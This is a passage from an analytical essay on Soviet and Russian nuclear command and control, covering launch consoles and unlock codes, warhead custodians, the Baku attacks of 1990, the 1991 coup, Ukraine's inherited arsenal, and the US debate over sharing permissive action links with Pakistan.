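According to Sokov, the three consoles gave their owners different powers. The leader's Cheget could raise the alert level and, after the early warning system had detected an American launch, send codes to unblock the launch command. The owners of the other two could normally use them to confer with the leader and advise him. They could order a launch only if a preliminary order had already gone out and the leader's console had been out of contact for a long time.

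Other accounts give the ministers and generals more power. Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the coup of August 1991, concluded that all three men could authorize nuclear use. Tertrais found that most informed sources agreed, while some said all three had to act together. Podvig thinks it almost certain that a Soviet general secretary could not give the order alone, but adds that there is no reliable information about who had to join the call.

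The Soviet system also had a check against a leader who wanted to strike first. According to the 2001 chapter, the command system accepted a launch order only after the early warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, officers at the General Staff's command post had to create the signal by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister. This worked like a two-person rule for the leader and the minister, provided the officers respected it.

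Those officers were hard to restrain because the General Staff held the unlock codes. Blair (1993) writes that it held them to keep lower echelons from launching missiles without authority. The locks therefore helped prevent missile crews from launching without the General Staff's approval, but did much less to prevent the General Staff from launching without the political leader's approval. An analyst quoted by The Moscow Times said that most of the weapons "can physically be enabled without any need for authorization".

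Some codes could also be held outside the General Staff. Perimeter, a reserve system, uses rockets that broadcast the launch order and codes while flying over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. In a crisis, the General Staff could send part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker south of Moscow, so that retaliation could be ordered from there if an attack destroyed the headquarters. Blair describes the bunker's equipment as almost wholly automatic, with a small team carrying out a few mechanical steps. Podvig says the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic mode but never used it, so somebody would still have to judge the situation. The CIA warning from the 1990s suggested that the codes might also be fairly widely held at alternative command centres.

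### Where the lock sits

The Soviet Union seems to have put much of its effort into locking communications links, with the preliminary command, and launchers, with enabling codes. These locks could stop a missile crew that had a warhead already fitted and needed only to fire it, but not necessarily a custodian with a warhead in a depot. The warhead could still be in working order even if every launcher was locked.

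Such a custodian would still face practical obstacles. Norris writes that many strategic warheads were thought to have environmental sensors like the American ones. Detonating such a warhead after removing it from its missile would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible with enough time. The custodian could also give the warhead to someone who had a suitable missile and its codes.

A lock inside the warhead would stop the custodian as well as the crew from using the weapon without the code. The government would no longer have to rely on the custodian's loyalty to prevent this, although he could still hide the weapon or refuse to release it. The Su-24M procedure appears to have partly achieved this protection. The storage team had to perform the first arming step and the crew needed codes for the last one, so neither group could arm the bomb alone. Once the team had finished and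 the crew had its envelope, however, only discipline kept the crew from arming the bomb without authorization.

### Did locks replace the Soviet custodians?

The Soviet Union kept the 12th Main Directorate after introducing locks, so for the arsenal as a whole it added locks to separate custody, though their role differed by weapon. Custodians had already handed armed missiles over to silo and submarine crews, so blocking devices on those missiles provided a safeguard that custodians no longer did. Tactical weapons stayed in the depots, where any locks supplemented the custodians. Norris describes how, in January 1992, soldiers from a separate organisation guarded these weapons in special bunkers. Each weapon reportedly rested on a sensor that would alert central command if anyone moved it improperly. The trucks that carried the weapons reportedly needed a secret code to start.

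In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the strategic rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. The incident shows the value of people who can question an order, although it involved missile commanders rather than custodians.

Separate custody is vulnerable when warheads are moved. The Federation of American Scientists, in *12th Main Directorate* (2000), identifies theft during transport as the main opportunity for criminals or terrorists. Russian warheads travel regularly between storage sites and maintenance plants, mostly by rail. During the war in Ukraine, a former American official told Scripps News that Russia might be taking trucks and weapons from the troops who guard these shipments to equip units at the front.

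### Current practice and Belarus

Russia still keeps its tactical warheads apart from the forces that would use them. Podvig wrote in February 2025 that all work on nuclear weapons is strictly separated from the operations of the general armed forces, and that none of the tactical weapons are deployed. He has identified 12 national storage sites and 35 smaller ones at military bases. At an airbase, the directorate's troops keep custody of a weapon until they load it onto an aircraft that is ready to leave. Verkhovtsev says that all personnel who work with warheads take polygraph tests and that the directorate screens them for drug use.

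Russia says it has also placed nuclear warheads in Belarus. *Nuclear complex*, a page on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project website, lists a post about a joint Russian-Belarusian exercise with non-strategic nuclear forces. An exercise does not show how many warheads are in Belarus or who guards them. If Russia follows its usual practice, soldiers of the 12th Main Directorate hold the warheads in a depot and would release them only on orders from Moscow.

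Keeping warheads in Belarus under Russian custody would resemble the American arrangement with NATO allies and carry the same danger, that the host might seize the weapons. A lock on Russian launchers would not help if Belarusian troops captured the depot and had launchers of their own. Russia would depend on locks in the warheads, if they have any, and on how long the custodians could hold the depot.

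## Soviet nuclear control in the crises of 1990 to 1992

The Soviet Union had both custodians and coded locks when it began to break up. Between 1990 and 1992, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly attacked nuclear weapon stores, a group of officials in Moscow seized the president's powers, and Ukraine gained possession of part of the arsenal. The fullest account of all three crises is Nikolai Sokov's, in the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, though he could confirm little about Azerbaijan and other sources contradict him on Moscow.

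### Baku, January 1990

In January 1990 violence broke out in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. The Popular Front, a loose movement with many members who wanted independence, led the opposition but didn't fully control its followers. Nimet Panakhov, a radical nationalist, reportedly promised a crowd he would take control of Soviet nuclear weapons.

The Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok wrote in 2004 that nationalists attacked a unit near Baku that looked after nuclear warheads for the air defence forces. They captured its commander and exchanged fire with his men, but did not get the weapons. According to Khodarenok, the unit could defend itself only because it had orders to dig trenches in advance.

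An anonymous participant, interviewed in the summer of 1991, described a confrontation at a military airfield near the city. At least three bombers had come to fly nuclear weapons out to Russia. As they prepared to leave, a crowd of mostly women, children and old men broke through the perimeter and stood on the runway. The crews then heard that armed men were on their way in trucks or buses. The captain of the lead bomber decided to use its automatic cannon. The gunner fired into the concrete close to the aircraft and gradually raised his aim, cutting a trench half a metre deep towards the crowd. The people scattered and the bombers took off.

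The writers Leslie and Andrew Cockburn report a 24-hour battle at a naval base on the Caspian Sea where, they say, the navy stored nuclear torpedoes. Sokov isn't sure the torpedoes were there, because the Soviet navy faced no major enemy fleet in that sea.

The airfield story is the best supported, because a source from a different agency confirmed its outline. Nobody has independently confirmed Khodarenok's story, and he and the Cockburns may have described the same fight. Even the number of nuclear units in Azerbaijan comes from a Russian Wikipedia article. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, wrote that reports of an attack on a depot near Baku had surfaced in January 1990, but that their accuracy was still unclear. The reports at least show that the story was not invented later.

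None of these accounts mentions a coded lock. Guards and aircrews kept the attackers from taking any weapons, and a lock would have mattered only if one had been taken. Kramer thought that separatists who captured a weapon would almost certainly be unable to use it, though he conceded that precise information about Soviet designs was unavailable. Separatists could still have bargained with a weapon they were unable to use.

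The government responded mainly by moving the weapons. According to Kramer, troops began removing them from the Baltic republics and the Caucasus in the spring of 1990. Sokov thinks that by the spring of 1991 tactical weapons remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Norris quotes a Soviet marshal who said in December 1990 that practically every republic still had tactical weapons, so the withdrawal may have been slower than Kramer's account implies.

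Because they were moving warheads quickly, officers often chose whichever depot was closest or had spare room. As a result, some depots held more warheads than their safety limits allowed, a problem that took about 15 years to solve.

### The president's briefcase

In August 1991 the threat came from the top of the government. The plotters, who called themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency, included Vice President Gennady Yanayev, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov. President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. A small team of officers nearby looked after his portable console, the Cheget.

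Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the officers' testimony to prosecutors. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, their communications equipment and television went dead. General Valentin Varennikov, the head of the ground forces, had come with the plotters' delegation. He told the watch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Kirillov, that the cutoff was deliberate and would last 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew about it. When Kirillov asked a KGB general what was going on, the general told him it was none of his business.

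In Moscow, the duty officer told Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who was responsible for the president's nuclear command link, that a rockslide had damaged the cable. The next morning, guards at Foros turned away the relief crew, who learned about the coup from a borrowed transistor radio. That evening the officers flew to Moscow with the console, whose memory had been erased.

The KGB ran the president's telephones and guarded his gate, so its chairman could isolate him using powers the agency already had, and the plotters did not need to break a lock or steal a code. Gorbachev was without his console for about 73 hours by Sokov's count, or a few hours longer according to The Moscow Times.

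### Could three men take over the arsenal?

Sokov argues that the plotters gained more than the symbol of Gorbachev's power. In his view, shifting control of the arsenal took only three people:

1. The KGB chairman cut the president's communications.
2. The command system registered the president's console as out of contact, which gave the consoles of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff their full powers.
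3. The owners of those consoles could then raise the alert level and, if the early warning system detected an attack, order retaliation.

Sokov doesn't know whether the two men could have ordered a launch without an attack.

Boldyrev's testimony suggests the opposite. He told prosecutors that disconnecting the president's console disabled the whole command system. Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow also deactivated the other two consoles. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, told an Italian newspaper soon afterwards that he had changed the codes, which made all three briefcases useless. Sokov doubts this account because nuclear forces went on alert during the coup and the order probably went through the command system.

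*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives another reason to question the final step of Sokov's argument. When the leader was out of contact, the General Staff's command centre could launch with its own codes only if sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the leader had already given preliminary permission. There is no evidence that Gorbachev had given this permission. However, the General Staff could order some steps to raise readiness without him. Sokov's claim about the alert is therefore better supported than his claim about a launch.

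These rules worked only if officers followed them, and the General Staff had the unlock codes. The prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces throughout. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised Soviet military industry, also said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president.

Kramer argued at the time that removing Gorbachev's codes made a launch harder, because many officers had to carry out a precise sequence of steps. His argument holds only if at least one of them would have refused an order from the defence minister and the chief of staff to skip a step.

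The plotters also had a legal route to nuclear authority, but they apparently never completed it. Under Soviet succession rules, Yanayev should have received a backup console if Gorbachev died or left office. Only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin found no evidence that it did. He suggests that senior officers were in no hurry to give the console to a man who was visibly shaking at his press conference and might soon be out of power.

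### The alert of 19 August

At 6 a.m. on 19 August, Yazov told senior officers to put the armed forces on increased combat readiness. General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force during the coup, described this order to a Russian parliamentary hearing in February 1992. The transcript appears in *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996).

Sokov believes the alert covered the whole nuclear arsenal. A former submarine commander recalled that every missile submarine of the Northern Fleet, including those at the pier, was ready to fire. The Su-24M navigator whose arming procedure Sokov describes was at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East. At 7 a.m. Moscow time, soldiers of the 12th Main Directorate loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft for the first time he could remember. The crews received the envelope of arming codes and a second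 envelope with information about their target. For an hour they had to be ready to take off within 60 minutes of an order, and after that within four hours. If the navigator is right, most of the safeguards at that base were no longer in place before anyone ordered an attack.

The navigator's story comes from a blog entry posted twenty years later, in September 2011. It is plausible and detailed, but it is one man's memory of one base, and Sokov's conclusion about the whole arsenal goes well beyond it. Shaposhnikov testified that most military districts and fleets carried out only part of Yazov's order and concentrated on protecting their own camps, but he had an interest in making the armed forces look restrained and did not discuss nuclear weapons specifically. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991), the Soviet foreign minister insisted that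 nobody had changed the command structure of the rocket forces, but that could be true even if the forces had gone on alert.

### Commanders who might have refused

The journalist David Hoffman, whom Sokov cites, says that the heads of the strategic rocket forces, the air force and the navy did not support the coup. Tsypkin reports that the three agreed to block any nuclear orders from the plotters. A 2011 book review quoted on the blog Vukutu credits General Maksimov, the head of the rocket forces.

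Their position is less certain than these accounts suggest. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1993) names Shaposhnikov as one of the coup's main military participants and says that Admiral Chernavin, the head of the navy, considered Gorbachev unfit to command the armed forces. It cites Moiseyev, whose own role was disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) described Moiseyev as a supporter of the coup, but the newspaper printed a correction the next day saying this had not been established.

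According to *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), the armed forces did not mutiny against the plotters. On the night of 20 to 21 August, Yazov himself stopped the troops in Moscow, partly on Shaposhnikov's advice. There is no evidence that anyone asked the three commanders to launch a weapon, so their agreement, if it existed, was never tested.

Even a firm refusal might not have been enough. Sokov points out that the plotters included Varennikov, whose ground forces had their own nuclear weapons, and that the 12th Main Directorate seems to have followed its orders. If the Khabarovsk story is true, Shaposhnikov could not keep nuclear weapons off his own aircraft, because the order came from above him. Bruce Blair told the Los Angeles Times that some newer missiles could be fired by remote command from the top, without any action by their crews. Soviet designers had built this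 system to keep control with the central leadership, which included the plotters.

### Taking the telephones away from the KGB

In September 1991, after the coup, a separate service that answered directly to the president took over the leaders' bodyguards from the KGB. On 24 December, Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, created another agency to run government communications, including the president's telephones. Plotters would now need the help of two organisations to isolate a president in the same way.

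In 2003 President Vladimir Putin abolished the communications agency, and the part that ran government telephones went to the bodyguard service. Tsypkin thinks this would make Putin's lines hard to cut. The transfer kept the telephones out of the control of the KGB's main successor, but it also put one service in charge of both the president's guards and his telephones again, so he depends heavily on the loyalty of its chief.

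Shaposhnikov, who became defence minister after the coup, introduced a check on the military. He told the hearing that orders to move troops now needed signatures from both him and the chief of the General Staff, as well as approval from the president and parliament. The two signatures show who is responsible, but they would not stop a minister and a chief of staff who were plotting together.

The nuclear command system apparently did not change. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov proposed transferring the console held by the chief of the General Staff to the prime minister, so that a civilian would still have one if the president lost his. The government did not adopt the idea.

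### Ukraine's custodians change sides

Ukraine became independent as the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Norris estimates that it had about 4,000 nuclear warheads on its territory in January 1992, including 1,750 for long-range missiles and bombers.

The former republics agreed that Yeltsin would control the arsenal. Norris writes that the presidents of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had the right to veto any use of the weapons while some remained on their soil. But Sokov explains that although Yeltsin was supposed to consult the other three by a special telephone, they had no physical means of stopping him. Ukrainian officials therefore talked about installing equipment to block launch orders from Moscow.

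Moscow was also losing its hold on the people who had the weapons.

| Date | Event in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| February 1992 | About half the officers of a heavy bomber division swear allegiance to Ukraine |
| 23 February | President Leonid Kravchuk halts the withdrawal of tactical weapons to Russia |
| 5 April | Kravchuk orders his defence minister to take administrative command of the long-range forces |
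| End of April | Officers in all the long-range missile and bomber units have sworn allegiance |
| May | Staff of two warhead stores at air bases swear allegiance; the last tactical weapons leave for Russia |
| 1993 | The remaining warhead custodians complete the change |

After the missile and bomber crews had switched allegiance to Ukraine, the warhead custodians still answered to the 12th Main Directorate in Moscow. For months, therefore, Ukraine could deliver the warheads but did not possess all of them. Separate custody delayed the transfer, but the custodians lived in Ukraine and were under the same pressure as everyone else there.

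Moscow had taken precautions by the time they changed sides. It kept the arming codes, and the directorate had the targeting data erased from the warheads of air-launched cruise missiles. Sokov thinks that Ukraine became a nuclear state in practice once it had physical control of the weapons, and that it lacked only the codes.

### Nine months to gain control

Experts from Russia's strategic rocket forces estimated that Ukraine could gain operational control of the weapons in nine months. Sokov takes this figure from a 1995 book by Mitchell Reiss. A Ukrainian military study in the autumn of 1991 had reportedly concluded that gaining control was possible in principle. Khartron, an institute in Kharkiv that developed missile guidance systems, reportedly worked on doing so, probably until the end of 1992.

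Others think the estimate was too optimistic. Besides sending launch codes, Moscow may have been able to disable the missiles remotely, and Ukrainian engineers might have had trouble overriding that system. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, describes a meeting soon after independence at which officers of the rocket army in Ukraine told government officials that keeping a nuclear capability would require extensive and expensive new infrastructure.

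The officers were warning about a lasting arsenal rather than the locks, so their warning does not refute the nine-month estimate. Ukraine might have got past the locks within a year and still been unable to maintain or replace the warheads. According to unconfirmed information, a Kharkiv physics institute asked a Soviet weapons laboratory for maintenance manuals in December 1991 and received them because the laboratory still treated the request as routine.

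Working weapons might not have helped Ukraine against Russia, its most likely opponent. The 1991 study found that the long-range missiles could not hit targets nearer than the Urals, so they could not have struck Moscow. To threaten places farther east, Ukraine would still have had to retarget missiles aimed at the United States. The study recommended against trying to become a nuclear state.

Ukraine eventually gave up the weapons. The United States had made clear from the start that it expected every new state except Russia to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear arms, and Ukraine wanted recognition and aid. The locks left time for negotiation, but they did not force Ukraine to return the weapons, which gave it leverage even without the codes.

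The dispute led to an agreement in March 1992 under which Russian and Ukrainian officials checked the serial number of each departing tactical warhead against the directorate's records. Officials were less careful with other withdrawals. In 1997 the retired general Alexander Lebed alleged that his commission had found only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. The commission's head announced in 2004 that the commission had matched the records to the weapons, and no credible evidence has emerged that any were lost. But Russia apparently hadn't compared its records with the actual weapons until Lebed ordered the search in 1996.

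### Codes in different hands

The locks were useful in Ukraine because the people with the weapons and the people with the codes answered to different governments. In Moscow the year before, the generals who controlled the release of the codes either were part of the coup plot or worked for a minister who was. Longer codes or better locks would not have restrained them. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American arms control expert, said during the coup that "there are no safeguards in any country" if the top leadership becomes desperate.

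Separate custody was little help in Moscow either, because the 12th Main Directorate belonged to Yazov's own ministry. Custodians who answered to parliament, for example, would have had a reason to question his orders, but they could still have changed sides, as the custodians in Ukraine did. Sokov thinks the motivation of military personnel is the strongest defence during political upheaval, and that the danger is greatest when the state they swore allegiance to disappears.

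That danger applied to the code holders as well as the custodians. In the first months of 1992, Shaposhnikov commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, which were supposed to report to several presidents but in practice reported to none. He and his chief of staff had two of the three consoles. TIME (1992) reported that Yeltsin's console worked only with Shaposhnikov's, and that Western intelligence had lost track of the third for a time after the coup. By March 1992, officials who reported only to Yeltsin had all the consoles. Until then, the locks on the weapons in Ukraine depended on a command in Moscow whose allegiance was unsettled.

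## Whether to share lock technology with other nuclear states

Foreign governments had a strong interest in keeping Soviet nuclear weapons and codes secure, but few ways to help. In 1991 the United States set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which provided storage containers, bullet-proof blankets, secure rail cars and a plutonium store. The programme dealt with weapons Russia was retiring, so it did not raise the question of whether to help improve control over weapons still in use.

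American officials have discussed permissive action links, a type of code lock, with other nuclear states. After September 2001, they argued over whether to give these locks to Pakistan.

### Offers to Moscow, London, Paris and Beijing

American officials are said to have offered Moscow information about PALs in 1971, while the two governments were negotiating an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. This is the earliest reported approach and the least well documented, and no public record shows that Moscow received designs or hardware. In the agreement, which they signed that September, each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use and to improve them as it saw fit.

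Stein and Feaver wrote that American officials tried to describe PAL technology to the British, who showed little interest. In *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, a study for the US Congress, Squassoni (2005) cites this as evidence that the subject is sensitive even between the closest allies. The offer seems to have gone no further. Britain also had its own reason to refuse, since a captain carrying out a "last resort" letter could not wait for a code from London.

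France received some American help, though probably not a lock. In November 2007 David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* mentioned past American aid to France and Russia on "delicate points of nuclear security". *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) quotes their article at length. The political scientist Richard Ullman reported in 1989 that American officials had secretly guided French weapon scientists from the 1970s, partly by telling them whether their own ideas were on the right track, which could teach them a good deal without showing them American drawings. It is unclear whether the guidance covered coded locks.

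China reportedly showed interest in lock technology in the early 1990s. According to Sanger and Broad, the Clinton administration decided against sharing it for fear of teaching China too much about American weapons.

None of these four countries is known to have received an American lock. At most, they heard how the locks worked or got advice on their own designs.

### The case for sharing

The political scientist Dan Caldwell proposed sharing PALs in a 1987 article in the journal *Survival*. Lewis considers it one of the two best arguments for the idea, along with a 1993 article by Gregory Giles on safeguarding undeclared arsenals.

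Supporters of sharing point out that a lock protects people outside the country that owns the weapon. Thieves who take a bomb in one country may detonate it in another, and an unauthorized launch could start a war that spreads. Because a lock does not add warheads, extend the range of missiles or make explosions bigger, a government can in principle give one even to a rival without becoming less safe, provided the rival does not change how it deploys its weapons.

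The argument became more urgent after the attacks of September 2001. Many nuclear experts in the American government wanted to offer PALs to Pakistan because they considered its arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorist groups. Squassoni lists reasons for concern, including Pakistan's relationship with the Taliban and repeated attempts to assassinate its president, Pervez Musharraf. She also mentions A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Locks would have been useful against someone who stole a warhead, but they would not have stopped Khan, who sold equipment and a bomb design rather than finished weapons.

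Help may also do harm outside the country that receives it. A government still deciding whether to build nuclear weapons may be less worried about the dangers if it expects foreign experts to help manage them. In 1996 Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou modelled the American response to a new nuclear state as a choice between condemning it, striking its weapons and assisting it.

The basic trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that help lowers the chance of an unauthorized explosion by *a*, and that such an explosion would do harm *L*. Help also raises the chance that some other state builds nuclear weapons by *b*, and a new nuclear state would do harm *M*. Helping reduces the expected harm if

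*a* × *L* > *b* × *M*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that help cuts the chance of an unauthorized explosion over ten years from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, so that *a* is 0.005. If a new nuclear state is half as bad as an unauthorized explosion, help is worthwhile as long as *b*, the added chance of a new nuclear state, is below 0.01. Nobody can estimate these quantities well, but the inequality shows why help is easier to justify after a country has built its weapons. By 2001, Pakistan already had the bomb, so refusing to help it could only influence other countries.

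### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so the treaty classes both as non-nuclear-weapon states, although neither has joined it.

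Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also bars them from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons, or to acquire control over them. This second restriction does not apply to American help with French or Russian locks, but it may apply to help with Pakistani locks because the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state.

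Much depends on the meaning of "control". Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, examines the word in connection with nuclear sharing, the practice of stationing weapons in allied countries and training allied forces to use them. She notes that it can mean either a restraining or directing influence over something, or power over it. Either meaning leaves room for dispute about how much influence or power counts as control.

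Supporters of sharing can reply that Pakistan already controls its weapons, so a lock would change which Pakistanis could use them without giving Pakistan a weapon it lacked. But according to Squassoni, the negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meant "manufacture" to cover the whole process of acquiring a weapon. She thinks the matching ban on receiving assistance, in Article II, presumably covers permissive action links (PALs). India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, so Article II does not bind them, but Article I binds the United States whoever the recipient is.

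George Bunn, an American lawyer who helped draft the treaty, thought it unclear whether the treaty allowed even discussions about PALs. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, "would never approve" them. He was also reasonably confident that other American and international rules forbade such help. *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (CJR, 2007) explains that governments may often share equipment that has some use outside nuclear weapons, such as fences and radiation detectors, but PALs have no such use.

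Squassoni found no public State Department opinion on what would break Article I. She writes that help becomes more questionable the closer it comes to the weapons. Food aid could free up money for a bomb programme, but governments allow it because the connection is distant. By this test, a lock inside a warhead is about as questionable as help can get, even though it is meant to prevent the warhead's use.

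The journalist Steve Coll told CJR that some officials also worried the United States would lose leverage over Iran if it seemed to bend the rules for Pakistan, because the American case against Iran's nuclear programme rested on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This political objection is stronger than the legal one based on the wording of Article I, because even a legally defensible transfer could have reduced that leverage.

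### American law on weapons data

The second legal obstacle is U.S. law, which classifies most information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data, including some information about safety and security. Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, sets out when the president may authorize officials to share such data with another country.

One route, in subsection (c), covers data about nuclear weapons. The receiving country must already have made "substantial progress" in developing them and must be contributing materially to mutual defence. The data must also be necessary to improve that country's ability to design, develop or build nuclear weapons. This is a poor fit for Pakistan, since the United States wanted to make Pakistan's weapons more secure without making them better. Squassoni writes that only Britain met the "substantial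 progress" condition when Congress added it in 1954. She thought it unlikely that a president would use this route for India or Pakistan.

In 1994, Congress added another route, subsection (d), which lets the president authorize officials to share data needed to support "the control of and accounting for atomic weapons". The president must first determine that sharing the data would promote both countries' security without creating an unreasonable risk. The data does not have to improve the recipient's weapons.

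It is uncertain whether a PAL would qualify. "Control of and accounting for" may refer only to guarding weapons and keeping track of them, although a lock controls a weapon in a more literal sense. The United States would also need a formal agreement for cooperation with the other government, and in 2005 it had none with India or Pakistan. For non-nuclear-weapon states, such agreements normally require international inspections of all peaceful nuclear activities. The president may waive this requirement, but Squassoni knew of no case in which a president had.

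These are serious obstacles, but a president who wanted to share a lock could have asked Congress to amend the law. The treaty would have been much harder to change.

### The fear of granting recognition

Many governments refused to accept India and Pakistan as legitimate nuclear powers after their 1998 tests. Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, wrote a few months later that the United States could not concede this status "even by implication". He thought conceding it would break faith with states that had given up the chance to build nuclear weapons, and might encourage others to seek the same status by testing weapons. Official help with nuclear locks could look like such a concession.

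In 2002 Congress made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan to set up modern systems by September 2003 to protect their nuclear devices against theft and unauthorized use, and to work with them on this where appropriate. The legislators who negotiated the final text added that no such dialogue would recognize either country as a nuclear-weapon state. Other governments could still interpret the policy differently, though secret help would have avoided some of the publicity.

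Neither India nor Pakistan wanted to look as if it needed help. Squassoni describes a view that offers of help are tainted by hubris, because the established nuclear powers assume that they are responsible and poorer countries are not. The established powers have little basis for condescension, since American inspectors found a lone sentry guarding armed aircraft in Germany in 1960.

### Whether locks encourage deployment

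The hardest objection for supporters of sharing to answer is that locks may make a state more willing to deploy its weapons. Squassoni reports an observer's remark that PALs were also intended to make weapons more deployable, as happened when locks helped the United States disperse its weapons in Europe. In 2005, American policy was to keep India and Pakistan from deploying theirs. The 2002 law called on both countries not to deploy nuclear weapons and also to protect them better against unauthorized use.

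Suppose a country has 60 warheads, and each year a warhead has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being stolen if it is in a vault and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is in the field. Suppose also that locks keep nine out of ten thieves from using a stolen warhead.

| Arrangement | Usable weapons stolen per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| All 60 in vaults, no locks | 6 |
| All 60 in vaults, with locks | 0.6 |
| 30 in the field, with locks | About 30 |
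| 30 in the field, no locks | About 300 |

If the locks persuade the government to move 30 warheads, half its arsenal, into the field, the danger is about five times greater than with no locks. Moving as few as six would cancel the benefit. But if the government was going to deploy those 30 warheads anyway, the locks cut the danger by a factor of ten.

The dispute is therefore mainly about what the recipient would have done without the locks. Pakistan's record is mixed. American officials believed its military had begun preparing nuclear missiles during the 1999 Kargil conflict with India. But according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2007), there were no reports that Pakistan joined warheads to missiles during the high alerts of 2001 and 2002.

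Pakistan had strong incentives to move weapons forward with or without locks. Squassoni notes that its conventional forces were weaker than India's and that it was prepared to use nuclear weapons first. A government in that position may take its warheads out of storage in a crisis for fear of losing them, and the warheads would then be safer with locks. The objection that locks encourage deployment applies more to a country that is content to keep its warheads in vaults and hesitates to move them mainly because it distrusts its own officers.

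### Hidden features and exposed designs

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons. The suspicion was plausible because some American PALs accept a code that disables the weapon, and a foreign buyer would have to trust that its locks had no similar undisclosed code. The United States also guards against malicious parts in its own weapons.

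The buyer could try to check the lock by taking it apart, but the tamper protection that hinders a thief would also hinder an inspector. Washington could supply full drawings and a few extra locks for Pakistani engineers to dissect. But the more it revealed to prove that the lock could be trusted, the more it would also reveal about its own weapons. The engineers would learn how the lock detects tampering, which was the kind of knowledge some American officials did not want to give away.

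Disclosure would also be a problem for the recipient. A PAL must interrupt the arming circuits deep inside the warhead, so the people who fit it need to know how the warhead works. Squassoni expected India and Pakistan to find even visits to the perimeter of their nuclear sites too sensitive. Pakistan may also not have wanted American engineers to identify its foreign suppliers.

The timing made it harder for Pakistan to trust a lock from the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, Musharraf reportedly ordered Pakistan's nuclear weapons moved to at least six new secret locations. As the United States prepared to attack Afghanistan, Pakistan's leaders were unsure whether it would also strike their nuclear sites if they refused to cooperate.

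### Explaining a lock and supplying one

Several of these objections apply to sharing hardware but not to sharing ideas. A government can explain, without sending any equipment, that a lock should limit the number of tries at the code or that tampering should disable the weapon. The recipient then designs its own lock, keeps its drawings to itself and has no reason to fear a foreign kill switch.

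| What the supplier shares | What the recipient gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | An explanation of what a good lock should do | Much of this is already public |
| Advice | Comments on the recipient's own plans | The treaty may forbid it |
| Design data | Drawings and methods for detecting tampering | American secrecy law; risk to American weapons |
| Finished locks | Devices to fit inside warheads | Treaty objections; access to the warhead; fear of hidden features |

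Lewis recalls a 1999 newspaper article in which a friend of his argued that the coup in Pakistan that year showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. Publishing it would not single out Pakistan for help, so it would not imply recognition of Pakistan's nuclear status. By 2005, though, Squassoni thought that India and Pakistan had both probably learned all they could from public sources.

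Robert Windrem, a producer at NBC News who covered the American programme, told CJR that any country able to build a nuclear weapon can easily manufacture PALs, so he saw little practical difference between sharing ideas and sharing technology. He is probably right about a simple coded switch, but protection against bypass is harder. A country may know that a weapon should disable itself when someone tampers with it, yet still struggle to build one that does so reliably and never by accident.

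Sharing ideas about lock design, instead of the locks themselves, does not answer the objection that locks could encourage deployment. A government that trusts a lock it built itself may feel just as free to move its warheads into the field as one with an imported lock.

### What Pakistan received after 2001

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. Atomic scientists favoured technical sharing, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfers would be illegal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. The second time, the Bush administration decided not to share PALs, which Sanger and Broad attribute to the legal restrictions.

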